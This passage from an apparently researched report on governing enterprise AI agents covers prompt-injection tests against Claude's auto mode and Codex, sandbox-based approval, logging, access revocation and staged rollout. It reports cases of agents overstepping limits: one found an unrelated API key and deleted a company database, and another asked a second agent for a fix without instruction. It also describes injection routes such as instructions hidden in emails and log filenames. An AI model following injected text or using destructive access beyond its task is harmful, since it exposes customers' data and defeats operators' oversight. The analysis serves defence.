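Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

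Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the held-back attacks are better evidence of real improvement. Anthropic points out that Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. It also isn't an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. A successful attack would have caused harm such as data theft or financial fraud. The test also covered Codex.

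| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Three Claude models, checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode explains very little of the zero attack success rate. Without it, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same Claude models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. Because so few attacks succeeded without the classifier, the test is mainly evidence about the models. Auto-review cut Codex's rate by more than two-thirds.

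The comparison may also favour Anthropic. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which it did not test. It used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

A low success rate per attempt protects a company only if attackers make few attempts, and sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

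| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.83% (Codex with Auto-review) | 12 | More than 99% |
| 4% (still possible after no successes in 72 scenarios) | 17 | 98% |
| 0.09% (Claude models with checks off) | 770 | 9% |

The score of zero in the middle row doesn't rule out that around 4% of all possible scenarios would defeat auto mode. At that rate, 72 scenarios picked at random would include no such scenario about 5% of the time (0.96^72 ≈ 0.05), which is unlikely but possible. The 720 attempts don't reduce this uncertainty much, because we learn little about one scenario by running another ten times.

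The table assumes that attempts are independent, which is a simplification. Codex's 5.83% amounts to 42 successes in 720 attempts, and these could have come from as few as five scenarios. An attacker who repeated a single scenario might succeed within a try or two, or never, depending on the scenario. The figure of 12 attempts therefore applies to attacks picked at random. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the table understates the risk. They can also spread their attempts across many companies, and 770 emails to 770 different mailboxes would give an even chance of at least one success. Willison has argued for this reason that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

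Independent researchers have gone further than the commissioned tests. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that usually succeeded against auto mode, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In a stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed most risky actions when the user's instructions were ambiguous, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

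According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is isolation combined with limits on network traffic. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". These statements fit the evidence better than the claim to have defeated the lethal trifecta.

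### Judging effects instead of commands

People and classifiers usually judge a command by its text rather than by what it will do. The same cleanup command might delete temporary files when run in one folder and source code when run in another, depending on a settings file that neither the person nor the classifier has read.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before approval. Caper records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to contact the network. A separate model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise Caper restores the previous state and gives the agent the reason.

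On a benchmark of 682 programming tasks with hidden dangers, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The agent finished fewer tasks safely with auto mode (44.0%) than with no approval step (57.4%). The auto mode figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it, because the agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models. The agent with no approval step also ran in a different harness, so the small gap between 19.7% and 14.8% may not come from the classifier.

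A fairer comparison kept Claude Code and both models the same and replaced only auto mode's classifier with Caper. On a second benchmark, which hid the harm inside the tools that a command runs, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Giving the reviewing model the report also reduced how often it blocked harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones, from 61.8% to 1.0%. Caper's median decision time was 3.2 seconds.

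Caper can't rehearse actions that need a network connection. Its sandbox has none, because nobody can roll back a message once it is sent. Wu, Chen and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about Caper and delays the harm until after approval. The approach is much better suited to code than to the retailer's emails, but an approval prompt could use the same idea and show a person the effect of an action instead of the command.

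### Decisions that merit a person's attention

Given these results, asking people to approve every command is a poor use of their attention. A classifier did far better than people on obvious dangers, and fatigue doesn't affect it. It is weakest at judging what the user agreed to, which the user knows.

Some users already divide the work roughly this way. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous.

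It is worth asking a person to approve an action when it is hard to undo or affects someone outside the conversation, and the approval prompt shows enough for the person to judge it. Under this rule, the support worker has few decisions to make about the retailer's agent.

| Proposed action | What should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search the open case or save a draft | Existing permissions, with no prompt | The worker can correct or delete a draft |
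| Run code to total the disputed charges | A classifier, with the code in a sandbox | The worker can't judge code, and the sandbox limits the harm |
| Send the whole customer list to an outside address | A deny rule | No complaint requires it, so nobody should be able to approve it by mistake |
| Send a reply to the customer | The worker | Nobody can recall it, and the worker knows what the customer asked |
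| Promise an unusually large refund or sign up to a new service | Someone with authority over the money | It commits the company to something the worker may have no right to agree to |

Reading forty replies a day is still a lot, so the retailer could let the agent send fixed answers to simple questions, such as opening hours, and have the worker review only replies that contain personal data or promise money. How often people reject plans suggests that approving a plan at the start of a task is also a good use of their attention. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read the customer's emails, so an injected instruction can still change what the agent does afterwards. A classifier can compare those later actions with the user's request.

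An approval prompt should show what the worker needs to judge the action. For a reply, that means the recipient, the full text and any other customer's data it contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, so that users don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without reading them, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

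A company can also test whether its own staff read the prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally showing one that anyone paying attention would refuse. If most of them approve it, the company should replace that prompt with a rule or a narrower permission.

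## Monitoring agents and withdrawing their access

Some harmful actions will get past every rule, classifier and approval prompt. A company then has to notice what happened, work out why and withdraw the agent's access, and it can't do any of this well without a record of the agent's actions.

### What a usable record holds

OpenAI advises companies to record at least who started the work, which agent did it, the task, the tool and destination, any approvals or blocks, and the result. The table applies this list to the retailer's agent and adds what Claude Cowork can export, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

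| The record should hold | Retailer's example | What Claude Cowork exports |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | The support worker | The user's email address and account number |
| Which agent and task | The agent answering one complaint | The product's name, a session number and a number for the prompt |
| Tool and destination | The send action and the customer's address | The tool's name, but the address only if the company turns on content capture |
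| Approval | The worker agreed to send the reply | The decision, and whether a person or a setting made it |
| Result | The email went out | Success or failure |

The prompt's number is especially useful because one request can set off dozens of actions. An investigator can search for that number to follow the work from the worker's request to the final email.

A "success" status means only that the tool ran, so it can also apply to an email that gives one customer another customer's address. OpenAI therefore recommends recording the tool's effect too, so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from a disclosure that went through.

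The harness's log can also help staff understand why an agent acted. Clinton reports that after Anthropic's incident-response agent posted in Slack, staff read its recorded reasoning, in which it concluded that its own job was done and considered fixing the problem anyway. An application's log would have shown only the post. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of its choices, but it gave the staff a starting point.

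A strict network setting can accidentally stop monitoring. Cowork sends its events from inside its virtual machine, so if a company restricts network access and forgets to add its log server to the egress allowlist, those events are lost without an error. The company can check for this by running a harmless action and looking for it in the log.

### Telling an agent from its user

Suppose the email provider's log shows that the support worker's account sent a customer list to an unfamiliar address at 2:14 a.m. If the agent uses the worker's delegated identity, the entry could look the same whether the worker stole the list, a thief used the worker's password, the agent followed a hidden instruction or the agent chose the wrong recipient.

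Each explanation needs a different response. If the investigator assumes the password was stolen and resets it, the hidden instruction stays in the mailbox, and the agent may follow it again the next night. If the investigator suspects the worker, an innocent person may face a disciplinary hearing.

The harness's log can settle the question if it shows a matching send at 2:14. A missing entry is much weaker evidence, because the event may never have reached the log server, or the worker may have linked the mailbox to an unapproved agent. The evidence is better when the application's own log identifies both the agent and the worker.

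Many companies don't have such evidence. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), only 32% said their organisation could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some of the other 68% may have been able to do so fairly clearly, so the survey's summary overstates the result by describing them all as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it, though most of them agreed only somewhat.

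Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Still, the answers about accounts suggest why attribution is hard. Forty-three percent of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and some did both.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The fullest record would include every prompt, reply and tool result. For the retailer, that would mean copying customers' complaints into the security team's log system, where more staff could read them and a thief could steal them from a second place. Prompts can also expose employees' private information, since a worker might ask the agent for help with a message about sick leave or a complaint about a manager.

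Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, at 46%, in a survey of 600 chief information security officers. The security company Trellix ran the survey (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of Claude Cowork leave prompts, replies and tool inputs out of the exported events unless a company turns on content capture. The events always include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, and an error message may repeat part of a request.

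Content capture doesn't cover scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, which people are least likely to be watching. The exported events also include the size of a tool's result but not its text, so a customer's email with a hidden instruction wouldn't appear in them.

Anthropic now also lets Enterprise customers retrieve whole session transcripts, including prompts, responses and tool activity, through a beta feature described in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. In July, Clinton had listed the lack of such coverage for Cowork as a gap. The transcripts make investigations much easier, but they also let some employees read their colleagues' conversations with the agent.

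The retailer could collect basic data on every action and open a transcript only after an incident and with a second person's agreement. This fits OpenAI's advice to keep references and decisions while minimising content. But basic data won't show an unfamiliar recipient, so the retailer would have to watch for those in the email provider's log.

### What the visibility surveys asked

Companies tend to be more confident in their monitoring than their own survey answers justify. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software that limits how far a breach can spread. In the survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

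The answers to the second question suggest that about half of companies couldn't fully reconstruct an incident. That question is much more demanding than the first, because a company could know which databases its agents use without logging each query. The 35-point gap therefore doesn't show that a third of companies are mistaken about their agents' access.

Other surveys, all by or for companies that sell a remedy, show similar gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that Token Security commissioned this survey of 418 professionals. Finding an unknown agent can mean that monitoring works, but 41% had found unknown agents several times.

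Delinea surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders, and 87% reported that an AI tool or agent had reached sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. According to Clubic, about three-quarters of those cases were confirmed, which would be roughly 65% of organisations. Delinea also asked about the latest case, which leaves less room for general optimism. Only 19% noticed it as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer.

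### How quickly agents do harm

Clinton argues that responses measured in days are too slow for agents, and cites an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. The figure comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a study of 354 organisations that each had at least one material incident. The average was 81 days a year earlier, and organisations contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days.

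The study measured incidents involving people. Employee negligence caused 53%, malicious insiders 27% and credential theft 20%. DTEX, which sponsored the study and sells tools for detecting risky behaviour, announced the results in *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). A company can stop an agent without the interviews and legal advice that a case against an employee may need, so an agent incident would probably last less than 67 days.

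The security officers in Trellix's survey gave much shorter times for insider incidents, about seven hours to detect one and another eight to respond. These are their own estimates, and "respond" may not mean fully containing the incident. The definition of an insider also differed, since 78% of the officers included AI agents and other machine identities.

Even fifteen hours would be too long for some failures. No monitoring team could have intervened in time when an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

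Other harm builds up gradually, and faster monitoring can limit it. Suppose a manipulated agent opens one customer record every second. The table shows how many records it would open before the retailer contained it, with and without a limit on its speed.

| Agent's speed | Containment after 15 hours | Containment after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One record a second | 54,000 | 300 |
| At most 60 records an hour | 900 | 5 |

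The fast agent with a five-minute response exposes fewer records than the slow agent with a fifteen-hour response. Good monitoring could therefore let the retailer remove a speed limit that frustrates its workers. But a five-minute response at 2 a.m. almost certainly requires software that suspends the agent automatically. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), from Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, found that 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps.

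### Access that outlasts the task

In Delinea's survey, 42% of organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security reports that some companies instead revoke permissions on a schedule, wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Each of these methods leaves a period when the tool no longer needs its access but an attacker could still use it.

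Cequence found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or abandoned, and says many of them left working credentials behind. Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

Credentials that expire end an agent's access without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, unless they can also renew it. However, an agent working overnight may lose access halfway through its task. To prevent this, the company can have its credential service renew access, but only while the task is still open.

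Expiry might also have helped at PocketOS by making an API key unusable before the agent found it. According to Clubic, the agent ran into a credentials error and then found the key, which was unrelated to its task.

### Why stopping an agent does not revoke its access

Stopping an agent ends the process doing the work, while revoking its access invalidates its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because either can happen without the other.

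If the retailer only stops the agent, a token the agent has already passed to another service may still work. An attacker who copied the token could keep using it. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept it even after the issuer has revoked it.

If the retailer revokes only the email token, an agent that has already downloaded the customer list could still send it through another connector. Delinea's survey found that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session.

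Agents are harder to monitor and cut off when they use a worker's account or a shared service account. Disabling the worker's account stops the agent but also locks out the worker. Disabling a shared service account can break every other program that depends on it. An agent with its own identity is easier to cut off, so staff have less reason to hesitate.

In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations disabled the agent's identity to limit its access, 49% revoked session tokens and 42% shut down the computing environment. Respondents could give several answers, so the figures don't show how many take every step a given incident requires. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke a misbehaving agent's access quickly.

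### Stop, contain, recover, learn

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages. For example, an alert might show that the retailer's agent has sent one customer's details to another.

To stop an agent, the security team ends its task and any work it has handed to other agents. The team should save the logs before deleting a temporary machine, because evidence stored only there would be lost.

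To contain the incident, the team revokes the agent's token, checks that the email provider now rejects it, and looks for the same hidden instruction in other mailboxes. Clinton recommends planning three levels of restriction in advance. In Claude Cowork, an administrator can disable write actions in one connector, remove access from a group, or turn off connectors for the whole organisation, including in active sessions. Turning off sending for the support team would let its agents keep searching and drafting during the investigation.

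OpenAI advises companies to automate only containment steps that have limited effects and were approved in advance. Suspending one agent after an unusual burst of searches would qualify. Shutting down every agent in the company should usually need a person's decision, because a false alarm would stop everyone's work.

**Recover.** The retailer reverses any wrong refunds, restores altered records and checks for anything the agent set up that is still running, such as a mail filter. It can't take back the disclosed details, but it can warn the customer whose details they are.

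**Learn.** The team turns the malicious email into a test and changes the permission that let it cause harm. It should decide in advance what must happen before the agent can resume work, because the pressure to restore a useful tool will be strong after an incident. OpenAI recommends rehearsing incidents that involve a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy.

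### What monitoring makes it reasonable to allow

Clinton's team accepted the incident-response agent partly because a record of every action went to the system where the company investigates security alerts, so anything unexpected would surface within minutes. The agent's narrow permissions limited the damage it could do before then.

By the same reasoning, the retailer's agent could correct customer records without approval if the database kept the old values and someone could restore them. The worker would save time on every correction, and the retailer would have to repair only the occasional mistake. Here, a log of old and new values is more useful than a transcript of the whole conversation.

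If there are too many alerts, the people who receive them will stop reading them, as users do with approval prompts. Repeated blocked actions should trigger an alert because they can reveal an attacker before an attack succeeds. They won't reveal every attacker, because a model that ignores a hidden instruction leaves no blocked action in the log.

Monitoring is a poor reason to allow an action that can't be reversed. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, an alert five seconds later comes too late to keep the list private. Disclosures, large payments and permanent deletions need a control that applies before the action, such as a deny rule, a narrower permission or a person's approval. A good record still reduces the consequences. If it shows that the agent sent three customers' details, the retailer can warn those three instead of everyone in the database.

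A company also has to keep its means of recovery out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS, whose backups went with its database.

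## Deciding how much access to grant

Backups and logs make some mistakes tolerable, but a company still has to decide which permissions to give its agents. Governments and the companies that sell agents give different advice on this.

### Three positions

The most cautious advice comes from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 1 May, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because a company may be able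 to simplify or drop it.

This advice, taken literally, rules out the retailer's support agent, because customers' complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. But the agencies write partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where a mistake can do far more damage than a wrong refund. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures.

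The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped write the guidance, has since given more permissive advice. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August recommends robust sandboxes and networks that deny connections by default for higher-risk deployments, which assumes that some organisations will run such deployments. The NCSC still says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

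Clinton, writing in July 2026, argues that a security chief's job is to make the risk from agents "legible and bounded", not to reduce it to zero. The company should know what each agent can do, limit the harm with enforced controls, and have someone with the right authority deliberately accept the remaining risk. He doesn't recommend approving everything, because he expects approval without controls to cause incidents, and the first serious one to set back a company's AI programme.

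OpenAI advised in August 2026 that companies start with a clearly defined purpose and only the access it needs, then widen that access as they gain evidence that the limits work. Each increase in access has to pass an "expansion gate". The company writes down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so they gain when customers grant more access. The agencies have no such interest, but they lose nothing when a company goes without a useful agent, and people would probably blame them for encouraging one that caused a breach. Some security chiefs who buy agents share Clinton's view of refusals. In Help Net Security's *The CISO selling confidence in a market full of breach headlines* (2026), Hrvoje Englman of the IT services company Span gives his opinion as a practitioner: "You cannot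 block progress. People will find ways around it."

All three positions involve starting small and enforcing limits outside the model. They differ on what must happen before an agent moves on to sensitive work. The agencies want to wait for standards to mature, a process no single company controls. OpenAI would rely on the company's own evidence, but doesn't specify how much is enough. Clinton would let an authorised person accept the remaining risk once its limits are clear.

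A hospital has good reason to follow the agencies on patient records. Clinton's position suits a retailer better, because a retailer that waited for mature standards would probably find some of its staff already using agents. However, that position depends on the company estimating the worst case accurately, and Anthropic's estimate for one of its own agents proved too low.

### Anthropic's four questions

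Clinton's team asks four questions about every agent it reviews. He illustrates them with Anthropic's incident-response agent. When a production system fails at 2 a.m., somebody has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and keep notes. Anthropic built the agent to take over most of that work.

| Question | Anthropic's answer for the incident-response agent |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | None, because it reads only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack |
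| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Read logs, create documents and post in Slack under a service account, with no edits, deletions, permission changes or outside destinations |
| What is the blast radius if it goes wrong? | Some mildly sensitive log lines appear in a restricted channel |
| What can the company observe? | Every action reaches the security team's monitoring system, so surprises surface within minutes |

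The answers describe the risk. Clinton then applies the principle of least agency, which means granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, so the agent can draft a report but can't edit an existing one.

The answer about untrusted content is the weakest, because outsiders write some of what ends up in a log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage, where whoever requests a file chooses the name that the log records, so an attacker could request a file whose name reads as an instruction. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested such attacks on a model that processed security logs, under 48 conditions. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions failed when the model was classifying events, but subtler manipulation worked across tasks, and summarising logs was the most vulnerable task. Some attacks got past all four defences tested. The model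 was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, so current models probably resist these attacks better.

Summarising logs is much of what the incident-response agent does, though its narrow permissions would have limited the harm.

Clinton's advice for agents that read nothing untrusted is harder to defend. He puts their agent-specific risk near zero and tells companies to move quickly, but the agent that reportedly deleted PocketOS's database did so without a malicious instruction. A company should therefore move quickly only if the agent also can't do anything destructive, which the company can check by asking the questions about actions and blast radius.

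### An upgrade with no new permissions

In November 2025 Anthropic switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent then messaged another agent on Slack to ask for a fix, during an incident that no person had yet joined.

Anthropic had worked out the worst case by considering only the agent's own tools. Posting in Slack had seemed like a way to inform people, but another agent that could write code also took requests there. This route existed before the model upgrade. Any model with the same permissions could have sent the message, though the older one hadn't.

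A company that had relied on the older model's limits, assuming a note-taking agent would never attempt a repair, would have lost its protection on the day of the upgrade. Anthropic's protection didn't depend on what either model could do, because a person still had to review the code. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions instead of relying on what they believe today's models can't do, and should design controls for the models of six months from now.

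US agencies now give similar advice. In practices published on 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommend controls that assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but companies that only use agents can apply them too.

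The same document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit policies. Anthropic's agent asked for a fix without being told to, but whether this broke a policy is debatable, since no rule forbade asking. Anthropic welcomed the behaviour and has made such requests a regular part of its incident response. A bank that requires a named person to request every production change might have treated the same message as a breach.

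The episode only weakly supports Clinton's wider claim that controls work, because it is a single case with a good outcome, reported by a company that sells agents. He now says the worst case is a proposed code change that contains a line from a production log. That assumes careful reviewers, because they have to stop a misread or manipulated log from leading to a change in production.

### Defining "without materially increasing exposure"

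Security leaders often want to make agents more useful "without materially increasing exposure". Under a workable definition, a new permission meets that standard if it does not create a complete new path by which an outsider could cause harm, and does not raise the agent's maximum completed effect, which is the worst it can do without someone else's approval.

A path is complete if an outsider's text can lead to the harm with no independent decision along the way. The company has to look for paths across all the agent's permissions, because one path can combine several of them. The condition about the maximum completed effect covers harm that agents cause without any outsider, as at PocketOS. The table applies both conditions to possible changes to the retailer's agent, which currently reads cases and saves drafts.

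| Change | New complete path? | Larger maximum completed effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Read stored copies of couriers' notices | No, because the agent still can't send or change anything | No, the worst result is still a bad draft |
| Correct delivery addresses | Yes, a hidden instruction could redirect a parcel | Yes, the parcel may leave before anyone restores the old address |
| Send replies to customers | Yes, a hidden instruction could disclose another customer's records | Yes, nobody can recall the email |

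Reading couriers' notices meets the definition, so the retailer can allow it without much debate. Correcting addresses can cause harm even if the database keeps the old values, because a warehouse may act on the new address within minutes. The retailer could still allow corrections for orders that have already arrived.

The incident-response agent shows how a company can misapply the definition. Anthropic hadn't counted the agent's existing path through Slack to the other agent, so a new model appeared to meet both conditions because no permission changed. Anyone applying the definition should therefore include every agent or program that acts on an agent's messages, up to the point where a person or an enforced rule decides.

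The definition also assumes that a person who approves a draft has actually made a decision, so a company should know how carefully its staff review drafts before relying on their approval.

### When extra exposure is worth accepting

Many useful permissions don't meet the definition. For those, the company has to compare the benefit with the added risk, and a break-even calculation is a simple way to start. The example below and all its figures are invented.

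A company has 500 office staff whose agents draft emails. If the agents could also send them, each person would save 3 minutes a day. That is 25 hours a day across the company, or 5,750 hours over 230 working days. At $80 an hour, that time is worth $460,000 a year. The company thinks a serious leak through an agent's email would cost $5 million.

Automatic sending pays for itself only if it raises the yearly chance of a leak by less than $460,000 ÷ $5 million, or 9.2 percentage points. That limit compares sending to anyone with not sending at all, but the company could also let agents send only to known contacts, meaning colleagues and established suppliers. Suppose this keeps 80% of the saving, or $368,000. Opening sending to everyone would then save only another $92,000, so it would have to add less than 1.84 percentage points of yearly risk.

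The table shows how the comparison can change the decision if sending to known contacts adds 1 point of yearly risk and sending to anyone adds 5.

| Option | Yearly saving | Expected yearly loss from leaks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Send to known contacts | $368,000 | $50,000 | $318,000 |
| Send to anyone | $460,000 | $250,000 | $210,000 |

Letting the agent send to anyone is worth $210,000 a year more than limiting it to drafts, so a company that compared only those two options would approve it. That company would be $108,000 a year worse off than if it had limited sending to known contacts.

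Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the threshold can be compared with test results. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its models with checks off succeeded 0.09% of the time. Suppose a malicious email has the same chance of causing a $5 million leak, and that the limit to known contacts would stop nearly all such leaks. About 20 malicious emails a year across all 500 mailboxes would then reach the 1.84-point threshold, and a company of that size could easily receive more. But the tests used coding tasks, and real attackers may do better or worse.

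Most leaks would also cost much less than $5 million if each agent could read only a little data. If a successful attack exposed one person's recent mail and cost $250,000, then under the same assumptions the company could tolerate about 400 malicious emails a year. Limiting what agents can read may therefore be the cheapest way to let them send information more freely.

The benefit is also uncertain. If only half of the 3 minutes turns into useful work, the thresholds fall to 4.6 and 0.92 points. A company that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should require a wider margin, because it could close before the gains from later years made up for the loss.

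The 80% depends on who is sending. An accountant writes mostly to colleagues and regular suppliers, and might keep nearly all the saving. The retailer's support workers write mostly to customers, so a rule about known contacts would save them almost nothing. For them, it is useful to ask the agencies' question of whether the task needs an agent. Ordinary software can answer questions about opening hours with a fixed text that a hidden instruction can't change.

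### A staged rollout

The same permission is more useful to some people than to others, so access should vary by role. The table lists suggested starting points for the retailer and a condition to meet before each increase in access.

| Role | Starting access | Possible next step | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support workers | Search cases and save drafts | Send fixed answers to simple questions | The email system rejects any other text |
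| Accounts staff | Read invoices and propose payments | Pay known suppliers small amounts | The payment system enforces the supplier list and the limit |
| Developers | Run code in a sandbox and download packages | Work overnight without approval prompts | Tests confirm that the code can't reach production keys |
| Buyers | Browse the open web on a machine without company data | Read internal price lists | The harness cuts off the network first |

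Each condition concerns a control outside the model, and many companies neglect these controls. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by Illumio, which sells containment software, 70% of respondents let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Companies that chose two other controls may still set such limits.

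Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio blames this on companies' reluctance to disrupt a useful agent. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This is a good reason to start with narrow access, since adding access later is easier than taking it away. OpenAI also prefers grants that expire to permanent ones. If the retailer gives its accounts team a new permission for three months, the access ends unless somebody makes a case for keeping it.

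Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, watch its records and then expand. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives. AWS, which sells agents, recommends starting with human approval and treating greater autonomy "like probation for a new hire", which a company can extend or reverse.

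A trial can't measure the risk of rare disasters. If 20 of the 500 staff in the invented example tried automatic sending for 20 working days, they would produce 400 days of use, about 0.35% of the company's yearly total. Even if the true risk of a leak were 5% a year, the chance of one happening during the trial would be less than 1 in 5,000, so a month without incidents is almost no evidence that automatic sending is safe.

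The trial can show how many minutes people save, how often controls block legitimate work, and whether the logs record what they should. The company has to stage attacks to test its defenses against them. OpenAI recommends placing malicious instructions in the content that agents retrieve, then checking that the controls prevent harm and that staff can stop the agent. The company should run these tests before deciding whether to expand access, because waiting for a real attack would take too long and do too much damage.

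**A fast path for low-risk requests.** Markovic reports that some of the organisations AWS interviewed still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. Some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. At the Brazilian bank Bradesco, Rafael Cavalcanti built a classification tree that sorts projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls, so a team can find out early what it will have to do.

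The retailer could use the two conditions for material exposure as its own decision tree. If a request meets both, the team gets access the same day, and the security team checks a sample afterwards. Otherwise, the request goes to someone who can weigh the benefit against the risk. Clinton advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve an agent, rather than just approving or rejecting it. For example, reviewers might allow an agent to draft customer emails and note what would be required for it to send them automatically.

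People who want access tend to describe their requests as harmless, so the security team should check the agent's actual settings where it can. It should also assess everything the agent will be able to do after the change, because two requests that are harmless separately could together create an attack path. Low risk is hard to prove, even for experts. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls for more research on proving that "low risk" actions by agents that defend networks are actually low risk. The lowest-risk actions by these agents often only advise a person, and drafting in an office similarly leaves the final action to a person.

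Every approval also needs an owner. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use should answer for the outcome, while the security chief answers for the limits and for how quickly the company can stop the agent. Otherwise the security team ends up responsible for business decisions by default. In Englman's example of what can happen without an owner, an engineer automates a process with five interacting agents and leaves for another job. The agents keep running, although nobody knows what they do or why.

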